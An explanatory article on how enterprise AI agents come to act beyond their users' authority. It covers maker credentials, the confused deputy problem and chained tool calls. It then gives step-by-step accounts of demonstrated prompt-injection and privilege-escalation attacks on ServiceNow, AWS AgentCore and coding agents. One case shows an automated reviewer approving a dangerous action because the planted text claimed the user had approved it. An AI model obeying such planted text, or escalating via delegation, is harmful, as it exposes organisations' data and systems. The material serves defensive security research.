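# Privilege escalation, maker-credential abuse and action chaining in enterprise AI agent platforms

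## What is an enterprise agent platform, and whose authority does an agent use?

An enterprise agent platform is a product in which a company's staff build, share and run AI agents that work inside the company's systems, such as its ticket queue, customer records, finance software and mail. Examples include Microsoft Copilot Studio, ServiceNow Now Assist and ChatGPT workspace agents. The person who builds and configures an agent is its maker (some vendors write "builder" or "author"), and makers are often not programmers. Pluto Security, a security firm that reverse-engineered Copilot Studio, estimates that someone can build an agent in an afternoon without writing code.

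OpenAI launched workspace agents on 22 April 2026 and has since made them generally available to business, enterprise and education customers. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an agent that the company's accounting team built to prepare parts of the month-end close, from journal entries to balance sheet reconciliations. Anyone on the team can run it in ChatGPT or add it to a Slack channel. An agent like this needs an account to access the finance system. It may use the account of the colleague who typed the request, its maker's account, or one of its own, and the choice largely determines what the colleague can do through the agent.

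### The parts of an agent

Microsoft defines an agent as an application that pursues a goal by assessing its context, making decisions and acting on them with the tools available to it. A language model at its centre takes in text and produces text, including requests to run tools. One agent can use several models. When Pluto Security ran its tests, a single message in Copilot Studio could pass through one model that planned the work, another that ran prompts inside a fixed step and a third that operated a web browser. The agent's maker could change each model.

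The maker also writes the instructions, a standing text that tells the model the agent's purpose and how to pursue it. Instructions steer the model but do not remove any of its access. An agent instructed not to discuss salaries can still read them if the account it uses can, which is why OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) treats instructions as guidance and independent controls as the means of containment.

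Tools are the functions an agent can call to read or change something in another system. Platforms also call them connectors or actions. Microsoft's *Use Power Platform connectors as tools* describes a connector as a wrapper around an API, the set of requests that an application accepts from other software. A maker can add tools one at a time or, for some services, as a group. The Outlook group for managing email includes tools for reading, drafting and sending, so a maker who adds the whole group to let an agent read mail also gives it the ability to send mail.

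Knowledge sources supply material for the agent's answers. *Inside Copilot Studio*, from the access-management vendor BeyondTrust, lists Salesforce, ServiceNow, databases and public websites as typical examples.

People reach the agent through channels such as Teams, Slack, WhatsApp or a web page. According to Microsoft, a Copilot Studio agent requires a Microsoft sign-in by default, and only its maker can use it. The maker can share it with the whole organisation or choose "No authentication", which lets anyone with the link talk to it. ChatGPT's sharing options within an organisation range from keeping an agent private to listing it in a company-wide directory. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* describes separate permissions for chatting with an agent and editing it. An editor can rewrite the instructions and publish a new version for everyone who uses the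 agent.

Some agents run without a person starting them. Microsoft's *Event trigger overview* explains that a trigger in Copilot Studio can respond to a new file in OneDrive, a finished task in Planner or the passing of a set interval. The trigger sends the agent a message describing the event, often with further instructions from the maker, and the agent acts on it. ChatGPT workspace agents can run on a schedule or when another program calls them.

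In a typical run, the platform gives the model the request, the maker's instructions and a description of each tool. The model picks a tool and fills in the values, such as a ticket number or a recipient's address. The platform makes the call under one of the available identities, which determines what the other system will allow. The platform then passes the result back to the model, which either answers or picks another tool.

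### Credentials, tokens and permissions

A credential, such as a password, key or certificate, is used to prove an account's identity. An identity service (Entra ID in Microsoft's products) checks the credential and issues an access token, a piece of data that software attaches to later requests instead of the credential. A token usually expires, and it can limit what its holder may request.

A permission is a rule about what an account may do with a particular resource, such as read a ledger but not change it. Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions its work requires, so that a mistake or a theft does less damage.

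An agent can hold a valid credential for an action that nobody authorised it to take. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to pay for a renewal. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but renewal commits the company to a contract, and nobody gave the agent that task. OpenAI therefore advises companies to issue short-lived credentials that cover one task and one destination, and to check authorisation separately at the system where the action takes effect.

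### Prompt injection

The model receives everything as text, including the maker's instructions, the user's request, emails and web pages. It cannot reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from material it should work on. Prompt injection exploits this by planting text in content an agent reads, so that the agent treats the text as an instruction. An attacker can do this without an account on the platform by adding text to anything the agent will read, such as a support ticket or a shared document.

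BeyondTrust gives the example of an agent that summarises a mailbox. Hidden text in one message leads the agent to look for a password elsewhere in the inbox and put it in an image's web address. When the image loads on the user's screen, the request for it sends the password to the attacker's server. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, worked in much the same way.

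Vendors filter for such text. In Pluto Security's tests, Copilot Studio reliably caught planted content that read like a command. But it missed content with the same aim that was written like ordinary product copy, and the agent passed a planted link on to the user. Pluto saw this with text from a web service, from a connected subagent (a helper agent inside the main one) and from the description of an outside tool. Copilot Studio fetches tool descriptions again for each chat session, so the tool's operator can change the wording after the maker has reviewed it. Pluto says no detection layer is fully reliable.

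A prompt injection changes the tool calls a model makes, but not the permissions those calls run with. The harm it can do therefore depends heavily on the identity the tools run under.

### Three identities for a tool call

With **end-user credentials**, the agent calls the tool as the person using it. If the user lacks a permission, so does the agent. Microsoft says that in Copilot Studio, the agent asks the user to sign in to the connected service if they haven't already, then runs the action under their identity. This relies on what Microsoft calls the On-Behalf-Of flow, in which the agent receives a token the user has delegated and exchanges it for the access it needs to act as that user.

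With **maker credentials**, the maker signs in once while building the agent, and the agent then uses that connection no matter who is using the agent. BeyondTrust gives the example of a bot that answers questions about Jira, a ticket-tracking product, using the sign-in of the employee who made it. The bot answers everyone on the company's Slack, including guest subcontractors. Obsidian Security's *Maker Mode Security* (2026) calls this "maker mode" and its opposite "user mode". Pillar Security's *Maker-Identity Inheritance in Low-Code Agents* calls the risk "maker-identity inheritance" because the agent takes over its maker's standing access.

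An agent with an **agent identity** has its own account, and a company grants rights directly to that account. Microsoft intends this for autonomous agents that work in the background, such as one that monitors network logs.

| Setting | Whose rights apply | Microsoft's name | OpenAI's name | Security firms' names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-user credentials | The person using the agent | End-user credentials | End-user account | User mode (Obsidian Security) |
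| Maker credentials | The maker, whoever is using the agent | Maker-provided credentials | Agent-owned account, if the builder connects a personal account | Maker mode (Obsidian Security); maker credentials (BeyondTrust); maker-identity inheritance (Pillar Security) |
| Agent identity | The agent's own account | Agent identity, or Entra Agent ID | Agent-owned account, if the builder connects a service account | Agent identity (BeyondTrust) |

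OpenAI's "agent-owned account" appears twice because the label covers two different arrangements. The builder can connect a service account, which is an account for software rather than a person, as OpenAI recommends. The builder can also connect a personal account, in which case the agent runs on maker credentials even though the menu label is still "agent-owned".

In Microsoft Copilot Studio, an agent can have its own identity and still make tool calls under someone else's. Every new agent there has needed an Entra Agent ID since July 2026, according to the software firm Simform. But Microsoft's *App registration, agent identities, and authentication for Copilot Studio* explains that Teams is the only channel that uses the agent's own token from end to end. In other channels, connectors still use their existing sign-in method. The company directory can therefore show an administrator that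 an agent exists, but not which account a tool uses, because that depends on how the maker configured the tool's connection.

Sources disagree about whose credentials a Copilot Studio agent uses by default. Obsidian Security calls maker mode the default, and BeyondTrust found that the product "often" preselects it when a maker sets up a tool. According to Microsoft's documentation, however, connectors ask for the user's credentials unless the maker changes the setting, in which case a scan warns the maker before publication. Microsoft's documentation is the better guide to the intended default, but BeyondTrust's researchers were working in the product itself. Defaults can also differ between tools and over time, so it is safest to check each tool. Makers can choose either option until an administrator removes one.

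Sometimes the platform limits whose credentials an agent can use. End-user credentials require a user who can sign in, and an agent running unattended has no user present. Under Microsoft's guidance, event triggers can use only the maker's credentials, and an agent that runs unattended needs maker credentials for every action that requires a sign-in. A Microsoft notice reposted by the IT company itelio announced a public preview of triggers that use end-user credentials for 30 July 2026. Triggers that use maker credentials continue to work as before. Slack imposes a similar limit on ChatGPT agents. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026), Slack cannot pause a run while each person signs in, so the agent generally uses a shared connection or one that its builder has set up.

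### The clerk and the administrator

We use one example throughout. A support clerk is allowed to read tickets, write tickets and read the FAQ. A finance administrator has those three permissions and four more. The administrator builds an agent to help with supplier queries and gives it three tools.

| Action | Support clerk may do it | Finance administrator may do it | Agent has a tool for it |
|---|---|---|---|
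| Read tickets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write tickets | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read the FAQ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read payroll | No | Yes | No |
| Read the ledger | No | Yes | Yes |
| Edit vendor details | No | Yes | No |
| Send external mail | No | Yes | Yes |

Suppose the administrator shares the agent with the support team, and a clerk asks it what the company paid a supplier last month. With end-user credentials, the agent calls the ledger as the clerk, and the ledger rejects the request. With maker credentials, the agent calls the ledger as the administrator, and the clerk gets the figures. With an agent identity, the result depends on the rights the company gave that account. If the account can read the ledger, the clerk gets the figures unless some further check takes account of who asked. In all three cases, the agent can't access payroll because it has no tool for it, even though the administrator's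 sign-in would allow access.

A person's effective authority is everything they can cause to happen through an agent, regardless of the rights they hold directly. When the agent runs on its maker's credentials, the clerk's effective authority includes the ledger and external mail, even though the clerk's own account allows neither.

### Three risks, and how one feeds another

The clerk who reads the ledger through the agent has gained access that nobody granted, which is privilege escalation. The agent has acted as a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its legitimate powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. This can happen without an attack, since the clerk may have asked an honest question.

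Maker-credential abuse exploits an agent that runs on the sign-in of the person who built it. If an administrator built the agent, it uses the administrator's sign-in for everyone who can use the agent. A colleague with permission to edit the agent could also rewrite its instructions to use that sign-in for another purpose, without learning the administrator's password.

Action chaining is a sequence of individually permitted actions whose combined result was never permitted. For example, an administrator is allowed to read a company's ledger and to send external mail, but no one has approved mailing the ledger to a stranger. An agent can chain these actions while the administrator is using it, even if every call runs under the administrator's own identity.

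Maker credentials are one cause of privilege escalation, which gives an agent more actions to chain together. Obsidian Security describes an agent that holds its maker's administrator access to Salesforce and SharePoint. When a user whose data access is restricted by region invokes the agent, it reads customer records in Salesforce and writes a summary to a SharePoint site that the whole company can open.

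An outsider can trigger the same sequence through prompt injection. Suppose a customer plants instructions in a support ticket, and the clerk asks the agent to summarise the day's tickets. With maker credentials, an agent that follows those instructions can read the ledger and mail it out. With end-user credentials, the attempt fails because the clerk has no right to read the ledger. If the administrator asks for the same summary, however, end-user credentials permit both calls.

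## How can a person get through an agent what they may not reach directly?

The problem that lets the clerk get ledger figures through the administrator's agent is much older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes it through an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

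Tymshare's customers shared a compiler stored in a system directory called SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's staff had also set the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and store them in a file in SYSX. The compiler needed its own permission to write that file, so the staff gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its home directory, SYSX.

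The billing records were in SYSX too. One user learned the name of the billing file and typed it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked the licence and opened the file. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Every check had worked as designed, and Hardy found a problem with each obvious fix. The compiler could not refuse all files outside the user's own directory, because users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could not refuse all files in SYSX, because some people had legitimate access there. Banning only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. The code for saving output had been correct when programmers wrote it, but it became wrong when the staff granted the licence.

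Hardy argues that the compiler failed because it "serves two masters". It had authority from both the user who ran it and its licence, but no way to specify which one it was using. It should have written statistics under the licence and debugging output under the user's rights. A deputy is confused, in this sense, when it holds authority of its own and has no way to determine on whose behalf it is using it.

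Tymshare first added a system call that let a program "switch hats", or change which authority it was using. The compiler could then open the debugging file on the user's authority alone, and an attempt to open the billing file this way would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two hats, and the operating system controlled access to more than files. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, the user would give it another for the debugging file, and typing a file's name would not give the compiler access to it.

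### The formal condition

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the problem in terms of a permission graph. Users, databases, tools and the agent itself are points in the graph, and a link from one to another means that the first may access the second. If R is the set of links, a confused deputy attack occurs when the agent accesses a target and

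(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R.

A user can reach a resource they have no right to access by asking an agent that does have access. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent to show all salaries. The employee has no access to the HR database, but the agent has access for administrative tasks and runs the query.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (Gallo, 2026) also specifies a causal link: the deputy acts because the user sent a request. This excludes some harmless cases. An agent that reads the ledger every night for a scheduled reconciliation is not a confused deputy merely because a clerk also uses it.

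Siu and colleagues classify the salary case as a failure of source authorisation, the requirement that an agent execute instructions only from authorised sources. Checking this requires identifying which inputs led the model to act and tracing them to whoever or whatever produced them. If any source is unauthenticated, the action breaks the rule. Suppose a user asks a cooking assistant to order ingredients, and the recipe page contains an instruction to pay with a particular card. Following that instruction would break the rule even though paying serves the user's purpose, because only the user should choose the card.

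The paper then makes an exception for unauthenticated sources that influence an action serving the user's task, because otherwise nobody could ask an agent to follow a recipe. Read literally, the exception permits the card example, so the rule depends heavily on how strictly someone judges what serves the task.

The salary case also fits this rule awkwardly. The employee has signed in, so a check that only authenticates the source would pass the request. Siu and colleagues count it as a violation because the employee has no authority to order that particular access. Making every user sign in establishes their identity, but checking their authority requires a separate test.

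### What the clerk can cause to happen

Effective authority can be written as a set. Let T be the actions the agent has tools for, U the rights of the person using it, M the maker's rights, and A the rights of the agent's own account. The symbol ∩ means what two sets have in common. The excess is the part of the effective authority that is not in U.

| Setting | Effective authority | For the clerk | Excess |
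|---|---|---|---|
| End-user credentials | T ∩ U | Read tickets | None |
| Maker credentials | T ∩ M | Read tickets, read the ledger, send external mail | Read the ledger, send external mail |
| Agent identity, if the account can read tickets and the ledger | T ∩ A | Read tickets, read the ledger | Read the ledger |

With end-user credentials, the excess is zero whatever tools the maker adds, because T ∩ U contains nothing outside U, the user's own permissions. With maker credentials, the result no longer depends on U, so a clerk, a contractor and an auditor all get the same three actions. If the administrator adds a payroll tool, everyone who can use the agent immediately gains access to payroll.

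Microsoft's identity platform applies the same intersection to ordinary applications. Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* gives the example of an app with permission to update every profile in an organisation. The app can update anyone's profile when a suitable administrator uses it, but an employee without an administrator role can use it to update only their own. If the app acts as itself, with no user signed in, it has the full permission.

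Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* adds that an administrator who approves such a permission is judging the app, not its users. The user's own limits still apply. Maker credentials defeat this safeguard without breaking the rule. If the administrator signed in to create the connection, the ledger treats the administrator as the signed-in user, and the agent never exceeds the administrator's rights.

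The calculation must account for platforms that let the maker set credentials separately for each tool. The effective authority is then the union of what each tool allows. If the administrator switches only the ledger tool to end-user credentials, the clerk loses access to the ledger but can still send external mail. The calculation must also account for resources, because a label such as "read tickets" may cover different records for different people. Gallo therefore defines a privilege as an operation paired with a resource. If the clerk may read only one team's tickets and the administrator may read them all, maker credentials give the clerk excess privileges even though both can "read tickets".

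An excess is not always harmful. Microsoft recommends the maker's sign-in for low-risk lookups, such as a weather forecast or the support number for a postal code, and the user's sign-in where only some people should see the data. But a company may not notice a harmful excess. Obsidian Security's *AI Agent Privilege Escalation and Over-Permissioned Agents* (2026) points out that access reviews cover who holds a permission, not who can reach an account that holds it. Someone reviewing the clerk's access would find three rights, all appropriate to the job. To see that the clerk can reach the ledger, the reviewer would also need a list of the agents the clerk can use and the credentials their tools run on.

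### A direct request and a planted instruction

There are two routes to the ledger, and they call for different defences.

In the simpler route, a clerk with few rights asks an agent with many to use the ledger for them, and the agent does so. The ledger receives a valid credential and records a normal call. End-user credentials close this route because the agent is then refused wherever the clerk would be. Microsoft describes that refusal as intended behaviour.

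The other route is prompt injection, in which the agent reads an outsider's text while working for someone with more rights. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, UK National Cyber Security Centre, 2025) gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. The recruiter who runs the system has access that the applicant lacks. Researchers have demonstrated the same route on ServiceNow's agents.

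When a customer's ticket contains an instruction to send out the ledger, the outcome depends on who asks the agent to summarise the day's tickets.

| Who asks for the summary | Actions open to the planted text, end-user credentials | Actions open to the planted text, maker credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Support clerk | Read tickets | Read tickets, read the ledger, send external mail |
| Finance administrator | Read tickets, read the ledger, send external mail | Read tickets, read the ledger, send external mail |

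End-user credentials limit the agent to the rights of the person it is serving, but not to those of the person whose text it is following, who does not appear in the formula. The customer has no right to any of these actions, so everything the agent can do for the administrator exceeds the customer's rights. The setting protects the clerk's sessions well but barely protects the administrator's, which an attacker would most like to reach.

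Which of these routes counts as an attack depends on the definition. The condition from Siu and colleagues covers the clerk's direct request but not the planted instruction, because the user in the second case is the administrator, who may read the ledger. They treat the planted instruction separately, as an indirect prompt injection, which requires an unauthenticated source and an action that does not serve the user's task.

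*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation more widely, as any action beyond the minimum that the user's task requires. Mailing out the ledger while summarizing a ticket qualifies, even if the administrator is allowed to do it. Read literally, the definition excludes the clerk's direct question, because the agent has to read the ledger to answer it. A company that tests its agents against only one of these definitions could miss cases that the other covers.

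The two routes can also join up when one agent calls another. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, trace a case in which a user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox:

1. The agent reads a message containing text that asks for a payment.
2. It passes the request to a finance agent, but does not pass on the limit that the task was read-only.
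3. The payment tool receives a valid credential and carries out the payment.

The payment service can authenticate the caller but cannot detect that an email prompted the call. The finance agent has received what looks like a direct request from a colleague. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as the typical confused deputy failure between agents, in which an agent without a permission asks another that has it, and the second accepts the request as legitimate. Using end-user credentials for the inbox agent would not prevent the payment if the finance agent runs on its own account.

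David C passes on a rule for planted text from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The agent's authority becomes T ∩ U ∩ P, where P is the rights of whoever wrote the text. After reading a customer's ticket, the agent could no longer open the ledger or send mail, even when acting for the administrator. This would stop the attack, but it would also considerably limit the agent. The administrator built it to help with supplier queries, and under this rule it could not look up a payment after reading the supplier's question about it.

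### Is this just over-permissioning?

With the direct request, the problem is largely that the administrator shared too much access, and any badly configured program would leak the same data. A reporting dashboard that runs on the administrator's account would show the clerk the ledger without any language model. Ji and colleagues describe the same problem on Android, where an app with no location permission gets the phone's location through the system settings app. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) traces the agent version to Hardy and to the principle of least privilege, for which it cites a 1975 source. Surapani and colleagues say that none of the underlying security principles is new. The remedy, which is to make the call with the user's rights, is not new either.

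A conventional program limits what users can do with the authority it holds. A payslip kiosk may run on an account that can read the whole payroll, but its code acts as the access control by showing each employee only their own payslip. An agent's written instructions cannot enforce such a limit, so a maker who means to share one narrow function may share everything the tool can do.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) describes the model as an "untrusted parser". Software can check that the model has filled in a tool's fields with the right type of value. Such a check can reject a malformed account number, but it cannot establish that a well-formed one belongs to somebody the company should pay. If nothing else checks the call, the model has in effect supplied both the action and the authorisation for it. The paper audits three agent frameworks for this gap.

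The model is poorly suited to that role. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever sends a request. A model might still ask why a support clerk wants the ledger, as a bookkeeper might, but Surapani and colleagues point out that its decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt, so a refusal in testing does not guarantee one in use. Hardy could at least imagine examining every place where the compiler wrote a file, but nobody can list every sentence that might lead a model to call a tool.

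Planted text differs from ordinary over-permissioning because the administrator may have exactly the access the job requires. David C contrasts it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. Developers can prevent that with parameterised queries, which stop the database from running the field's contents as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation between commands and data. David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that developers can reduce the risk but not remove it.

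An agent with end-user credentials always acts with the authority of the person it serves, which would have saved Tymshare's billing file. To resist a planted instruction, it would also need to distinguish calls that stem from the customer's ticket from those that stem from the administrator's request. Siu and colleagues call that attribution an open research problem, for which current methods give only coarse approximations.

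This limits what anyone can expect of the model, but a company can still add protections around it. David C mainly recommends constraining the system's actions with safeguards that do not rely on a language model. If the platform withholds the ledger tool from every run that reads outside text, a planted instruction cannot open the ledger in that run, even if it completely confuses the model.

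## What do demonstrated escalations look like, step by step?

Withholding a tool from an agent that reads outside text does not work if the agent can get the same result through another agent. In November 2025 the security firm AppOmni published an attack of this kind on ServiceNow's Now Assist, in which a planted support ticket led an agent that summarises tickets to call on a more powerful one.

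### A planted ticket in Now Assist

Aaron Costello, the AppOmni researcher behind the work, set up a user who could file tickets but not read other people's. Costello also deployed two of ServiceNow's stock agents to a chat channel that only an administrator could use. One reads incident tickets and summarises them. The other reads, creates and updates records, including tickets. The attack then ran as follows:

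1. The user files a ticket whose description contains instructions to copy the text of a protected ticket into this one, with help from other agents if necessary. ServiceNow's access rules prevent the user from opening the protected ticket directly.
2. The administrator sets the summarising agent to work on the new ticket.
3. The agent reads the description and treats the instructions as part of its task. It cannot update records, so the platform finds an agent that can and passes the work on.
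4. The record-management agent reads the protected ticket and writes its contents into the user's ticket, using the administrator's rights.
5. The user opens their own ticket and reads the protected text.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got an agent to give a user the administrator role. Where the ServiceNow installation could send mail, Costello also had agents email the contents of records to an outside address. AppOmni calls this a "second-order" prompt injection, because the attacker never talks to the agent.

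Three defaults let one agent find the other:

- **The model supports discovery.** Agent discovery is a feature that lets an agent call others to finish a task. Customers could choose between ServiceNow's own model and one from Azure OpenAI, and both supported it.
- **Teams form automatically.** Agents can call each other only within a team, but ServiceNow puts all the agents on a channel into the same team.
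- **Publishing makes an agent discoverable.** An administrator has to turn this off to hide an agent from the rest of its team.

An administrator who publishes two agents for separate jobs has therefore, in effect, published one agent with both sets of tools. In the formula T ∩ U, T now includes the tools of every agent on the summarising agent's team, not only its own.

U was the administrator's full set of rights. By default, Now Assist agents run with the rights of whoever started the conversation, so this attack worked on an agent using end-user credentials. It matches the example of the finance administrator who asks for a summary of the day's tickets, but was carried out on a real product.

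ServiceNow told Costello that it intended these behaviours, and it updated its documentation to make them clearer. That leaves each customer's administrators to fix the problem. The reply is defensible in that every component did what its settings specified, and AppOmni itself blames configuration more than the model. The three defaults also don't enable the attack unless the tools involved run without a person's approval, and in Costello's later work a stock record-management agent did ask for approval before creating a record. Still, few administrators would expect that publishing a harmless agent beside a powerful one connects them, and AppOmni says most are unaware of the components that connect them.

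AppOmni, which sells a product for monitoring such agents, demonstrated that the route exists but gave no success rate.

### BodySnatcher

Costello's later ServiceNow attack, which AppOmni named BodySnatcher (CVE-2025-12420), required no existing account and no action by an administrator. An attacker who knew an administrator's email address could get an administrator account of their own.

The attack entered through Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's older chatbot. Companies connect it to services such as Slack so that staff can order hardware or file tickets without logging in to ServiceNow. Two checks protect these connections. The outside service presents a secret to prove it is a genuine integration, and ServiceNow then matches the person chatting to a ServiceNow account.

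Both checks failed in the connections that ServiceNow added for AI agents. ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer, so anyone who learned it could send messages to any company where those connections were active. ServiceNow also matched people to accounts by email address alone, without requiring a second factor such as a code from a phone, so anyone with the secret could send messages as any user whose address they knew.

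Hard-coded secrets and identity checks that accept a claimed identity without proof are old mistakes, and AppOmni rates their effect here, on their own, as fairly small. The chatbot ran fixed workflows that a developer had written. An attacker could write to the support staff in an administrator's name and hope that someone acted on the message, but the replies went to an address the attacker did not control.

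The agents made the flaw far more serious. Costello found an internal workflow that could start any active agent the apparent user had permission to run, including agents that the company had never deployed to a channel. ServiceNow also supplied its customers with a stock agent whose tool could create records in any table, including the tables that hold users and their roles. Costello combined these pieces:

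1. The attacker sends a message with the shared secret and an administrator's email address, and ServiceNow treats the sender as that administrator.
2. The message starts the stock agent and asks it to create a new user with the administrator role.
3. The tool requires confirmation before it writes each record. The attacker cannot see the agent's question, but waits a few seconds and sends an approval anyway, once for the user and once for the role.
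4. The attacker resets the new account's password through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logs in.

The agent carried out a plain request from a session that ServiceNow had attributed to an administrator. The rights in U were valid, but they belonged to the administrator, and someone else was typing. The confirmation step failed too, because whoever controlled the session could also give the approval. The attack did not depend on tricking the model, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would still have created the account.

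A fixed workflow limits the caller to the paths its developer wrote, while this agent could turn a written request into almost any change to the database. The language model was not essential to the harm, because an ordinary programming interface with the same reach, behind the same broken login, would have been just as dangerous. The official record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, emphasizes the excess power by listing the weakness as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", not as a failure of authentication.

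AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later ServiceNow updated most of the installations it hosts, gave a patch to customers who run their own, replaced the shared secret and removed the stock agent. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* gives ServiceNow's severity score as 9.3 out of 10. The public vulnerability record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), followed on 12 January 2026. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) reported no known exploitation at that point.

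Costello warns that the fix covers only what ServiceNow shipped. A customer can build an agent with the same access, connect it through an equally weak identity check, and leave it active long after people stop using it. Requiring single sign-on would not have been enough, since the attacker could have told the agent to change the login settings or create an open interface to the data.

### Cloud credentials in Amazon's AgentCore

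The ServiceNow attacks made agents misuse their tools. BeyondTrust instead targeted the credentials behind the tools in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the Amazon Web Services (AWS) platform on which developers build and run agents.

AgentCore runs each agent, and each sandbox where an agent executes code, in its own small virtual machine. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* explains that a company can give such a machine an execution role, which is an agent identity with its own AWS permissions. AgentCore makes temporary credentials for the role available inside the machine, where any running code can read them.

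In September 2026 BeyondTrust published a way to get code into Code Interpreter, AgentCore's sandbox for running code. Mascellino (2026), in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, describes a function in AWS's Python toolkit that installs software packages in the sandbox. The function put the package's name into an installation command and sent that command to the shell, the program that executes typed commands, so the shell also ran any command hidden in the name. Sergio Garcia, the BeyondTrust researcher, used this to read the role's temporary credentials.

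To start, the attacker needs only some influence over a package name. BeyondTrust says the name could come from a user, from untrusted content that an agent processes, or from a dependency file in an untrusted code repository. The attack also requires that the company is using a vulnerable version of the toolkit and has attached an execution role to the sandbox. Without a role, the sandbox holds no AWS credentials to steal.

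*A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026) describes the two attempts AWS needed to fix the problem. The original check rejected five characters with special meanings in a shell but allowed line breaks. In April 2026, AWS replaced it with a rule defining valid names. Garcia found that the rule accepted almost anything inside square brackets, which package names use to request optional features. AWS's second fix, released in July, made the shell treat the whole name as text. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) advises customers who cannot upgrade not to pass untrusted or model-generated input to the function.

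For agents with their own identity, this finding means that a short tool list limits access only if every request passes through the agent's tools. The supplier agent has no payroll tool, but someone who can run code where the credential is held can bypass the tools and reach payroll if the account allows it. The effective authority then grows from T ∩ A to A, everything the account may do.

BeyondTrust acknowledges that the virtual machine's isolation held. The attacker did not have to break out of the sandbox because the credentials were already in it. Detection is also difficult, because AWS's standard log records the creation of a sandbox but not the calls that run code in it. Customers can turn on further logging that records who made each call and when, but not the code they submitted.

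BeyondTrust also found a route that needs no software flaw. One AWS permission lets its holder run commands with full control of an agent's virtual machine, and so read the credentials for the agent's role. The model never receives the request, and none of the agent's safety controls run. AWS's ready-made "full access" policy for AgentCore includes this permission. An employee who has the permission and little else can obtain whatever rights the company gave the agent.

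The damage depends on the role. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the roles that AgentCore's starter toolkit creates by default. One of these roles would let an attacker who controlled a single agent read other agents' stored memories and run code in every code interpreter in the account. AWS responded by adding a security warning to its documentation.

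Zenity Labs, another security research group, showed in October 2026 that a prompt alone could start an escalation (summarised in ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent*, 2026). The researchers prompted a publicly accessible agent to use its web tool on an internal address. The agent collected its own credentials from that address and disclosed them. The default role then gave the researchers read, write and delete access to every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region. They could download the agents' code, read private conversations and alter long-term memories so that the hijacking would persist.

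### Planted text that arrives as a user's request

In the ServiceNow and AWS cases, privilege means what an account may do, but *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the word to mean how much weight a model gives to a piece of text.

Developers train models to follow some sources more readily than others. Instructions from the system come first, then requests from the user, then material that a tool returns, such as the contents of a file. The model knows which is which from labels supplied by the harness, the software that assembles the model's input and runs its tools. He and colleagues define three levels:

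tool < user < system-effective.

The top level covers system prompts and other standing instructions that outrank an ordinary request. Let P(c) be the level at which content c first enters the agent, and P′(c) the level at which the harness later presents it. Instruction privilege escalation occurs when P′(c) > P(c).

A harness can cause escalation during normal work. Suppose a coding agent finds a recommendation in a repository file to give the setup steps to a subagent, and follows it. The harness starts a new conversation for the subagent and enters the steps as a user message, although no user wrote them. The text has moved from the tool level to the user level, and nothing in the new conversation records its origin.

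He et al. tried this on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with a program that let outsiders run commands on the user's machine. When Codex read a file containing a request to start the program, it inspected the code, identified the danger and refused. But when the main agent delegated the same request to a subagent, the subagent started the program.

They then turned on automatic permission review, in which a separate model approves or blocks each proposed action. The reviewer rated the action as high risk but allowed it on the ground that "the user explicitly approved this exact action". The user had approved nothing, and the claimed approval was part of the planted text.

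In the full test, the attacker controlled only files in a repository that the agent read while setting up a to-do application, and could not change the user's request, the harness, the models or any permission. The attacker's 13 objectives included stealing a service key, deleting a database and installing a persistent backdoor on the machine. As a baseline, He and colleagues ran three earlier attack methods that leave the planted text at the tool level, with up to ten attempts for each.

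| Coding agent and model | Objectives reached at the tool level | Objectives reached by delegation | Success per attempt, no reviewer | Success per attempt, with reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 31.7% | 37.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% | No reviewer available |
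| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 61.7% | 59.1% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 64.9% | No reviewer available |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 72.5% | No reviewer available |

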